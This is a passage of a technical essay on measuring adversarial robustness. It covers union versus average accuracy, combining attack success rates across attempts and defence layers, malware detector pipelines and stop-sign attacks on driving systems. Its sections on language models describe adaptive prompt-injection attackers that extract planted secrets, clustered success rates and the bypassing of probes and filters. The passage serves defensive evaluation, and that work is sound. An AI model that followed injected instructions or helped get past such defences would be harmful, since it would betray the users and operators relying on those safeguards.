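MSD scores more than five points higher than ERMC on average accuracy across attacks but lower on union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under every attack. MSD's high $\ell_1$ score raises its average, but many of the images it classifies correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks are misclassified under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so they don't count toward the union. The two measures also rank the methods in opposite orders on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, although the union scores there differ by only 0.65 points and repeated runs varied by almost as much.

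The table also shows that the failures overlap strongly. Robust CurveMoE classifies 73.58% of the unaltered photographs correctly. If the three kinds of attack had fooled it independently on those photographs, the union would be about 28%. It is actually 39.65%, only a little below the lowest single score. The lowest score seems a fair approximation of the union for attacks this closely related, but it may not be for editing a photograph and staging a dent, which have much less in common.

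Longer and more varied lists of attacks give worse results. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and spatial changes such as rotation, at 20 strengths each. Defences had made progress on the average across attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. A model can do worse than chance because the attacker looks for changes to the picture that make the model wrong, and those changes don't affect a random guess.

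Some researchers still report the benchmark's average. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the benchmark to compare training methods by their accuracy on ordinary images, the computation they require and an average robustness score. A method can have a higher average score than another but be less robust to the union of attacks, as the comparison of MSD and ERMC shows.

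A figure labelled "worst case" may not be a union score either. *Auto-ART* uses the term for a model's lowest score under any one kind of change. Across ten models, that score was on average 23.5 points below the $\ell_\infty$ score and 11.2 points below the average over all kinds. The union score could be lower still, because it cannot exceed the lowest single score.

### The best attack overall and the best attack for each input

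In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) looked for an attack that is always best. They split eight known attacks into six kinds of component, such as the method of taking steps and the choice of starting point, and combined these in every possible way. This produced 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets covering images, malware, phishing and network intrusion, and found that no single attack was best at every budget.

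Rankings of attacks also carried over poorly from one setting to another. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a classifier trained to resist attacks. A tester who chose attacks by their results on the ordinary classifier would have tested the robust one with some of the weakest attacks.

Sheatsley and colleagues therefore defined a theoretical best-of-all attack, the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, it takes the results of whichever attack lowers the model's overall accuracy the most. This is a sensible benchmark for single attacks, but it doesn't count every input that at least one attack fools. In the example with 100 photographs, it would select staging and count 30 failures, even if editing fooled up to 20 others. In that case, an attacker who chose separately for each photograph could fool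 more than 30.

Later benchmarks combine attacks input by input. AttackBench, the subject of *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores each attack by how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks together. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on it. For every image they record the smallest change with which any attack succeeded,

$$d(x)=\min_{a} d_a(x),$$

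where $d_a(x)$ is the size of the change that attack $a$ needed. The share of images with $d(x)>\varepsilon$ is then the union robustness at budget $\varepsilon$, and plotting it for every $\varepsilon$ gives a curve instead of a single number. The curve matters because models can change places along it. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

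This minimum works only within one kind of change. An $\ell_1$ distance of 12 and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255 are in different units, so taking the smaller number would be meaningless. To combine kinds, testers first have to choose a limit for each and then count the inputs that the model still gets right under every attack. *S2O*, for example, reports unions for two sets of limits, one allowing $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255 and $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, and the other allowing 8/255 and 1.5. Unions cannot be compared unless their limits are reported.

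Two of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of kinds of change can matter. One was trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes alone and the other against all three kinds.

| Training | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Average | Highest possible union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ only | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| Against all three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |

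The averages are almost equal. RobustBench ranks models under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits but not under $\ell_1$ limits, so someone who relied on it would see the first model's strengths but miss its 7.8% result under $\ell_1$.

### Attacks missing from the list

Adding an attack to the union can reduce the number of inputs counted as safe but cannot increase it. Robustness measured against a union of real attacks is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness. The gap between the two depends on what the testers left out.

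For ordinary image classifiers under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, existing combinations of attacks may not miss much. Scionis and colleagues compared a new combination of attacks with AutoAttack, the package of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, on 13 models they had not used to design the new combination. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the two sets of robust accuracies differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that better attacks of this type would change little. The results are less settled under an $\ell_2$ limit, where the new combination gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack on average, and 15.5% rather than 20.3% for one ImageNet model.

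All the attacks in the new combination need full access to the model and follow its gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fairly evaluate defences that obscure the gradients. On such a model, many attacks could give similar but wrong estimates of robustness.

Zhang and Wang's experiments show how much difference an attack built for one particular defence can make. In their model, small routing programs send each image through specialised sub-networks. They designed an attack that steers the image towards the sub-network specialised in $\ell_1$ changes and then fools that sub-network with $\ell_\infty$ changes. They also varied a rule that keeps lopsided specialists out of the model. On ImageNet-100, relaxing the rule had these effects:

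| Test | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ attacks | 67.62% | 69.29% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 54.34% | 54.91% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 41.96% | 47.53% |
| Attack aimed at one specialist | 38.18% | 15.67% |

All three standard scores improved while accuracy under the targeted attack fell by more than half. A buyer with only the standard scores would have chosen the much weaker version. Even under the strict rule, accuracy under the targeted attack was 38.18%, lower than the 39.65% union that Zhang and Wang report for the standard attacks. If the targeted attack kept to the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, the model's union over all four attacks is at most 38.18%.

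### Attackers who adapt

Lists of attacks on language models are much further from complete, because an attacker can write any text. Each time an adaptive attacker revises an injection, the new text is in effect another attack to add to the list. Chen and colleagues' browser tests show how far these revisions can raise success rates.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker, a program built on a language model, developed its injections over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The researchers also attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings, and all three revealed every planted secret. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude took longer. A tester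 who stopped after ten rounds would therefore have ranked Claude above the other two, although all three ended with the same score.

One defence did stop every leak in 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary program code to check the model's responses before delivery. If those attacks had been independent draws from everything an attacker might try, the leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But they came from the same attacking program, so the result is strong evidence about that program and weaker evidence about attackers using other methods. Planted secrets are also easier to check for than many other harms. A filter can search a reply for a known password, but it would need the correct amount to detect an inflated repair payment.

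*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The defences that did best on 420 cases with fixed injections had low attack success rates on those cases, but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack.

How developers build these defences may be part of the explanation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that many developers use examples of specific attacks when they design a defence and count on it to generalise. The defence may then do well on a public benchmark because the benchmark resembles those examples. The paper also reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If so, a very good score on a fixed list of attacks is a reason to test further, though not a bad sign in itself, since a defence that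 really works would also score well.

Classifiers outside language and vision have the same problem. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran 15 attacks on 12 detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam. Existing methods that combine several models or train on several attacks did not reliably improve resistance to an adaptive attacker. The researchers' own training method did better but, like the others, it was tested only against the attacks they had implemented. For malware, testers should count an attack as successful only if the altered file evades the detector and still does its damage, since a file that no longer runs is useless to the attacker.

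### A kind of change chosen after training

Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that, for some classification problems, no small model can resist kinds of change to its input that nobody has listed yet.

In a simplified version of the construction, each input consists of three encrypted messages. Each message contains the correct label, 0 or 1, and has its own key. The keys are so large that the model can store only one. The attacker may replace one of the three messages, and the measure of change determines which one.

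If the developers know the measure before training, they can store the key to a message that the attacker cannot replace, and the model reads the correct label every time. But if the attacker chooses the measure after training, they can find out which message the model reads, pick a measure that allows changes to that message, and replace it with an encryption of the opposite label. The model cannot detect the switch because it cannot read the other two messages. A larger model with all three keys could read every message and take the majority label, which would be correct because only one message is false.

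In the full version there are $n$ messages, and the size of a change from $x$ to $z$ is

$$\Delta_T(x,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\neq z_i],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i\in T\\ 1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker must keep the total below 1, so they cannot alter the messages in the set $T$ but can easily alter the rest. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing $T$. If a model of size $\ell$ is enough to resist the attacker when the developers know $T$ in advance, then one of size $n\ell$ is enough for every $T$. An attacker who chooses $T$ after training can fool any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than $n\ell/2$. A model of that size must contain nearly all of its training data.

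The problem is artificial, and the proof depends on cryptographic assumptions that Döttling and colleagues call mild. Robustness may well be easier to achieve for photographs of damaged cars. But the theorem rules out a training method that would make small models robust to unforeseen kinds of change in every problem. An assessor who hears that a small model resists "any attack" should therefore ask for an argument specific to the task. A proof can cover every change within a limit, including changes nobody has tried, but the developers have to state that limit.

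### Where a union is sound

For one model, one goal and a stated list of attacks, the union (the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds) is a sound summary. It requires no weights, and the testers don't have to assume how failures overlap because they have counted the overlap. For example, the insurer's records might show that at least one of two attacks fools model A on 55 of 100 photographs and model B on 40 of the same photographs. B would then be safer on those photographs against anyone limited to those two attacks.

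A union of attacks can also save testing time. Scionis and colleagues suggest first giving a new model a shorter version of the test, with fewer queries. If the model scores below the established model's result on the full test, testers can reject it, because further attacks from the same set cannot raise its score. In their example, testers can reject the new model after 4,000 queries per image, a third of the number in the full test.

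The example also shows why the list of attacks has to come first. The test covered only $\ell_\infty$ changes. The rejected model was trained against all three kinds of change, while the established model keeps 7.8% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks. If the list included $\ell_1$ attacks, the decision would probably go the other way.

The attacks on the list also need a common goal. Scionis and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, but a fraudster profits only if the insurer's classifier rates the damage as worse than it is. A union over all errors would include photographs that lead to smaller payments, so the insurer should count only errors in the fraudster's favour. Other scores do not fit into the table. A membership-inference test has a row for each person whose record may have been in the training data, and those rows cannot be combined with rows about photographs.

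The union also does not cover combined attacks unless the testers have tried them together. The classifier might rate a car correctly when somebody stages a dent, and when somebody edits an honest photograph of the car, but fail on an edited photograph of the staged dent. The insurer would need a third column for the combined attack, which could lower the union but could not raise it.

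## When success rates can be multiplied across attempts and layers

A fraud ring whose claim fails can file another, and an attacker who hides instructions for a language model in a web page can rewrite them as often as they like. The insurer can't predict the result of a hundred attempts from the success rate for single attempts alone. The same problem arises when an attacker has to beat several components in a row, each with its own published rate. The rates alone are not enough to establish that multiplying, the obvious calculation in both cases, is valid.

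### Many attempts by one attacker

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All of $k$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If $p$ is 2%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

But testers would also measure a 2% success rate if the attack always worked on one target in fifty and never on the others. Attempting it a hundred times on each target would then still succeed against only 2% of them.

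Real cases probably lie in between, with some targets weaker than others. If attempts succeed 4% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half, the average is again 2%, and 49% of targets are compromised within a hundred attempts. Differences between targets can only lower this share, as long as each target's rate stays fixed and attempts on it are independent. This is because $(1-p)^k$ is convex, so its average over unequal rates is at least its value at the average rate. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the share of targets compromised by an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

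An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than a constant success rate per query would imply. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. A constant rate would have given about 26 within 320.

### Prompt-injection rates by number of attempts

Anthropic reports prompt-injection results by number of attempts in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The results come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model, released in November 2025. The last column below applies the formula to each model's rate for one attempt.

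| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

If attacks always succeeded against the same targets, the measured rate over several attempts would equal the rate for one attempt. The results over ten or fifteen attempts are much closer to what independence would predict. For Fable 5.1, the gap may be only rounding, since attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the formula gives 1.0% using that rate. The 7,124 runs amount to about four per attack, so fifteen attempts presumably include several different texts, which would make them more independent than fifteen repeats of one text.

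The formula fails badly over a hundred attempts. About two thirds of the attacks on Opus 4.5 had not succeeded after ten attempts. From then on, those remaining succeeded at an average rate of about 0.65% per attempt, compared with 4.7% on the first attempt, because the easier attacks had already succeeded. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth.

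Anthropic's tests show that successful attacks are spread unevenly across scenarios. In the coding and computer use tests, Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, had 200 attempts at each one. The browser test allowed ten attempts. All the models below used extended thinking and had no filter against prompt injection.

| Model and task | Success per attempt | Scenarios that gave way | Expected if attempts were independent |
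|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |

(The coding figure for Fable 5.1 mostly describes an older model, Opus 4.8, because a safety filter diverted 95% of the requests to it.)

Opus 5 on computer use comes closest to the extreme in which attacks always succeed against some targets and never against others. Five attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If successes were distributed at random among the 14 scenarios, the chance of all five landing in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000. But 195 of the 200 attempts in that scenario failed, so an assessor who saw only one attempt would probably have missed the vulnerability.

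Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The success rates may well have changed, but the reason for the shortfall, that attacks succeed on easy targets first, doesn't depend on the model.

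Clustering also makes a good result less certain. Anthropic's browser products offer "auto mode", which puts one filter on the data coming into the model and another on the actions going out. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the attempts within each of the 110 scenarios either all succeed or all fail, the test amounts to 110 observations, and the limit rises to about 2.7%. Both calculations assume attacks like the ones tested, which the testers had developed against Opus 4.7 rather than against auto mode.

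### Attempts that end early, and attempts that share one text

Anthropic calls its adaptive coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually can't practise on the target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Suppose an attempt on the insurer succeeds with probability $p$, and the insurer catches and blocks the attacker after a failed attempt with probability $d$. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

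$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 2% and $d$ at 5%, the attacker has a 29% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without detection, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. The detection rate depends on the insurer's staff and records, so it can't be measured by testing the model alone.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose the email has a 2% chance of working on a given model, and works on every inbox or on none. The expected number of compromised inboxes is 20, the same as for a thousand independent attempts. But the attacker has a 2% chance of compromising all thousand inboxes and a 98% chance of compromising none, whereas independent attempts would almost certainly compromise at least one.

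The insurer can multiply the success rate by the number of attempts to get the expected number of successes, even without knowing how the attempts are related. If each successful claim costs 300 euros, it can multiply the expected number of successes per year by 300 to estimate the average yearly loss. But the chance of an exceptionally bad year does depend on how the attempts are related.

### Two checks in a row

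In a pipeline, each component's output determines what the next one receives or does. The strict version of the claims application is a pipeline, and multiplying its two rates gave 2%, assuming the failures are independent.

Without that assumption, if 200 of 1,000 fraudulent claims fool the classifier and 100 fool the checker, the number that fool both can be anywhere from 0 to 100. It is 0 if the two groups don't overlap, and 100 if every claim that fools the checker also fools the classifier. The application could therefore pay anywhere from 0 to 10% of fraudulent claims.

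For two layers that let through shares $p$ and $q$ of attacks, the general limits are

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

The upper limit holds because the attacks that beat both layers are a subset of those that beat either one. The lower limit holds because the share that beats at least one layer, $p+q-P(\text{both fail})$, cannot exceed 1. With $k$ layers, the upper limit is the smallest rate, and the lower limit is the sum of the rates minus $k-1$, or zero if that is negative. An insurer that wants to be safe can use the upper limit without knowing how the layers depend on each other, but each rate must describe the attacks the application will actually face.

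The correlation $\rho$ between the two failures shows where in this range the true figure lies:

$$P(\text{both fail})=pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} .$$

For the insurer, the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.1 raises the combined success rate from 2% to 3.2%. The proportional increase is larger when each layer stops more attacks. If two layers each let through 1% of attacks, the product is 0.01%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises the combined rate to about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Multiplying very small rates therefore requires stronger evidence that the layers are independent.

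Multiplication is always correct when the second rate is measured on attacks that have already beaten the first layer. If 60 of the 200 claims that fool the classifier also fool the checker, the application pays $0.20\times0.30=6\%$ of fraudulent claims. This calculation doesn't use the checker's published 10%. To find the 30%, testers can run the checker on the claims that got past the classifier, or record both results for every claim, as they would to calculate union robustness for one model.

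Anthropic's results show how far such conditional rates can vary. The company tested a stronger version of Shade on the 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes, which flag hidden instructions in tool outputs before the model acts on them.

| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
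| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The share of successful attacks that the probes let through, shown in the last column, varies by a factor of four between models. The probes helped least with Sonnet 5, the model that was most resistant without them. Perhaps a text subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 is also harder for a probe to recognise. Multiplying Sonnet 5's 19.47% success rate without probes by the share that remained for Opus 5 would have predicted about 4%, but the measured rate with probes was 15.76%.

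The probes also matter less over many attempts. They cut the success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, yet Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode "independently". An attack does have to get past each layer, but the layers' failures may still be correlated.

### Why failures coincide

Failures can coincide even if two layers have nothing in common, because some attacks are better than others. Suppose a fifth of fraudulent claims come from skilled forgers, who fool the insurer's classifier 80% of the time and its checker 50% of the time. The rest come from clumsy forgers, who fool the classifier 5% of the time and never fool the checker. The overall success rates are still 20% against the classifier and 10% against the checker. Within each group the failures are independent, but the share of claims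 that fool both checks is $0.2\times0.8\times0.5=8\%$, four times the product of the overall rates.

Shared training data adds to the problem. If both of the insurer's models were trained on its archive of detected frauds, neither was trained on the kinds of fraud that nobody detected. Using models from different companies may not help enough, since Chen and colleagues found that more than a quarter of their browser tasks were successfully attacked on all seven models they tested.

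Attackers can also use transfer attacks, which are built against one model or system and then used on another. Gray Swan selected the 1,804 attacks in its benchmark because they transferred well between models. It also trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Two layers built on related language models might therefore fail on the same text even if the attacker had access to neither.

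Attackers who choose which attacks to send may have the largest effect. If a fraud ring has copies of both checks, it can prepare many claims, test them on the copies and file only those that pass. Suppose 2% of its drafts fool both checks. The ring then needs 50 drafts on average for each usable claim, but every claim it files succeeds. The product of the two rates, even if correct, measures how many drafts the ring must prepare and is a poor guide to the share of filed claims that the insurer will pay.

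Dependence between layers can also help the defender. A change that gets an attack past one layer may make another layer more likely to detect it, as happens in some attacks on malware detectors.

### A malware detector with three layers

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents OBELISK, a detector built to study layers together. Antivirus companies appear to use similar pipelines but keep the details secret.

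OBELISK first compares a file with 236 signatures (patterns found in known malware) and a list of known harmless files. If nothing matches, a static model examines the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malware. The last layer is a behavioural model, which reads a report of what the program does in an emulator, a simulated computer. The signature check takes hundredths of a second, extracting the data for the static model about 0.26 seconds, and emulation about 8.1 seconds.

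In the standard version, a file goes to the emulator unless the first two layers have identified it as malware or found it on the harmless list. Malware that is not on that list therefore has to get past all three layers. To save time, the filtered versions also let the static model clear a file. They accept a file if the model's estimated probability of malware is $\delta$ or less, reject it if the probability is $1-\delta$ or more, and send only the files in between to the emulator.

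Ponte and colleagues tested 37 configurations, made up of the standard version and three families of filtered system, with each family at 12 values of $\delta$ from 0.0001 to about 0.037. The first family used the same trained models as the standard version. The second trained its static model only on files that the signature layer had not settled. The third did the same, and also trained its behavioural model only on files the static model was unsure about.

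The conditional rates show where filtering can help an attacker. Let $s$ be the share of malicious files that pass the signature layer. In the standard version, the static model fails to flag a share $v$ of these. In a filtered version, it clears a share $b$ and sends a share $u$ to the emulator. If the behavioural model clears a share $d$ of the malicious files it receives, which may differ between versions, the shares that evade the whole detector are

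$$\text{standard: } s\,v\,d \qquad\qquad \text{filtered: } s\,(b+u\,d).$$

The term $b$ accounts for files that bypass the last layer, and it grows as $\delta$ rises. A very small $\delta$ has a different drawback, because the static model can reject a file only when it assigns a probability of malware close to 1. At $\delta=0.0001$, a file scored as 99.9% likely to be malware still goes to the behavioural model, which may accept it.

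To test the configurations, Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families. They inserted content from harmless programs or added bytes at the end, without changing what the malware does. An automated search refined each alteration with up to 500 queries. Attackers knew the signatures, the static model, both, or nothing about the detector's internals. Those who did not know the static model practised on a substitute. A sample counted as undetected if any of the alterations in a set got it past the whole system, as in union robustness.

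In the standard version, the signature layer stopped about 75% of the attacks by attackers who didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% of the attacks by those who did. The upper limit for joint failure therefore means that at most about 25% of the attacks could evade the whole system in the first case and at most about 75% in the second, even though the layers are the same. The difference arises partly because content taken from harmless programs sometimes triggers a signature, so an edit that fools the static model can cause the signature layer to catch the file. An attacker who knows the signatures can choose other content.

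The behavioural layer contributed much less. It rarely stopped attacks that had already evaded the static model, so $d$ was close to 1 for these files. The version that was fastest to train belonged to the third family and had the largest $\delta$. Its behavioural model learned from 3,373 reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost no attacks that reached it. Yet on ordinary test files, this version detected about 96% of malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. Multiplying in the behavioural model's error rate on ordinary files would therefore have overstated the system's security, because the model added almost no protection against these attacks.

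The standard version was the most robust under almost every level of attacker knowledge, and tied with other versions when the attacker knew only the static model. It also took four seconds or more per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. The first two filtered families came next in robustness and the third came last. All three families were most robust at middle values of $\delta$, around 0.003 to 0.005, probably because of the two opposing effects in the formula. At the largest $\delta$, attackers who knew how to fool the static model could often ignore the layer behind it.

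The loss was moderate when the designers chose $\delta$ well. On average, the best configuration in the third family detected fewer attacks than the standard version, but by less than 10%, and the first family came even closer at a similar setting. An owner with enough computing power for training could therefore get quick verdicts while keeping most of the robustness. But attacks slow every version down, because altered files are larger and those that get past the first two layers trigger emulation, so an attacker may do some damage to the service even when the last layer catches the file.

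None of the attacks targeted the behavioural layer, because Ponte and colleagues knew of no stable public tools for doing so. They built their attacks against the early layers or a substitute, then tried them on the complete detector without refining them against its final verdict. The measured robustness is therefore an upper limit. Refining an attack against the full pipeline means waiting 8.1 seconds for the emulator after each query. Running 500 queries on each of 700 samples, one after another, would take about 33 days for a single method and configuration. Researchers have good reason to leave this test out, but an attacker who needs only one file to get through could run 500 queries on it in little more than an hour.

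## Whether a fooled component leads to harm

A fooled component doesn't always cause harm. A car that misses a stop sign in one camera image may detect it in the next. The system-level effect (a harm or rule violation by the whole application) depends on how the other components handle the error.

Researchers who attack the AI in self-driving vehicles seldom test whether fooling a component changes how the vehicle drives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, surveyed 53 papers on such attacks and defences, and only about a quarter of them tested this. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. Almost all attack studies on drones and speech recognition did test the whole system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, started with 9,748 search results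 and, after filtering by venue and relevance, kept 21 papers on attacks that made the vehicle itself fail.

Two experiments that followed errors through a whole system had opposite results. In one, detectors often missed STOP signs, but the car still stopped every time. In the other, misidentifying a file's type helped a malicious attachment get through Gmail.

### STOP signs that the car obeyed anyway

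Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that alter a STOP sign so that detectors miss it. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and ran four detectors on the videos. They then used the measured detection rates to simulate a car with the rest of a driving system: a tracker that follows objects from one image to the next, a planner, and steering and brake controls. The simulated car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

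Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks fooled the detector in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, but the car never crossed the stop line.

Most of this is due to distance. A car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 20 metres from 35 mph, so a missed sign matters only if the car still misses it at that distance. The table gives the share of video frames in which two of the detectors, both versions of the widely used YOLO, found the sign.

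| Distance | YOLO v5, ordinary sign | YOLO v5, altered sign | YOLO v2, ordinary sign | YOLO v2, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 91.2% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
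| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on YOLO v5 worked best beyond 30 metres, where the car still had plenty of time to brake. Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 88.2% of frames, so the tracker had started tracking it before the car had to brake.

The table also shows a problem with the component score, which is the share of missed frames averaged over the nine distances. An unaltered sign would score 26% on YOLO v5 and 66% on YOLO v2, because both detectors miss signs that are far away. The highest of the five scores, 71.2% on YOLO v2, is therefore only about five points above an unaltered sign's score. Some of the gap between the component results and the driving results exists because the score includes frames the detector would miss even without an attack.

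### How much a result of zero can prove

Each attack had 30 runs. With zero violations in 30 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as roughly 10%, at 95% confidence, which would be alarming for a car that meets STOP signs every day.

The evidence for YOLO v2 is even weaker. Wang, Luo and colleagues limited a later comparison to settings in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, and they left out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, although their first set of results lists no failures with ordinary signs. Without those two speeds, ten runs remain, and zero in ten is consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

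The simulation also spread the missed detections at random. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of images at some distance, the program removed each detection at that distance with 60% probability. Scattered misses rarely make a tracker lose an object. One tracker setting from the study drops an object only after six missed images in a row. If a detector misses 9.6% of images, as one did between 15 and 20 metres, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing six particular images in a row is about one in 1.3 million.

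Misses in successive frames probably aren't independent, because a car's camera takes nearly the same picture a twentieth of a second later. If one miss raised the chance of another to 80%, the chance of six in a row would be about 3%. Clustering can also help the car, since it produces longer unbroken stretches in which the detector sees the sign. The order of the misses matters because the car drops a sign only after six consecutive ones. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, but replaying the detector's output in its original order would show it.

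### Attacks designed for the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. They matched the sizes at which a sign appears to the camera during a real approach and concentrated the attack on the distances that matter for braking. Across the six settings they compared, the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70%.

The intermediate results are the most revealing part, because the researchers also tried the first change alone.

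| Attack | Success at all distances | Success at critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 at 25 mph, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| With realistic sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| With both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 at 35 mph, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| With realistic sizes | 42.0% | 29.8% | 30% |
| With both changes | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

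On YOLO v2, three more points of overall success came with a jump from no violations to nine in ten. An assessor who monitored only the overall score would hardly have noticed the change. (The 30% for YOLO v5 is three runs out of ten, which could be partly luck.)

The original attacks did cause violations in some cars. In one set of tests, the researchers kept the detector (YOLO v5), the altered sign and the speed (35 mph) the same, and varied the tracker and the brakes. With gentle braking, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another, but with hard braking it caused none under either setting.

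Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. Against YOLO v2, the pattern's success rate averaged about 67% over the nine distances, slightly below the 71.2% for the STOP sign attack. Yet the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 20% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 and 35 mph. The detector's short range may account for some of those collisions, but ranking the two attacks by component score would still have put the less dangerous one first.

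### Commercial cars that remember signs

Simulations don't show what happens in cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They built each attack against two public detectors and tested STOP signs, speed-limit signs or both, depending on what the car could recognise. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

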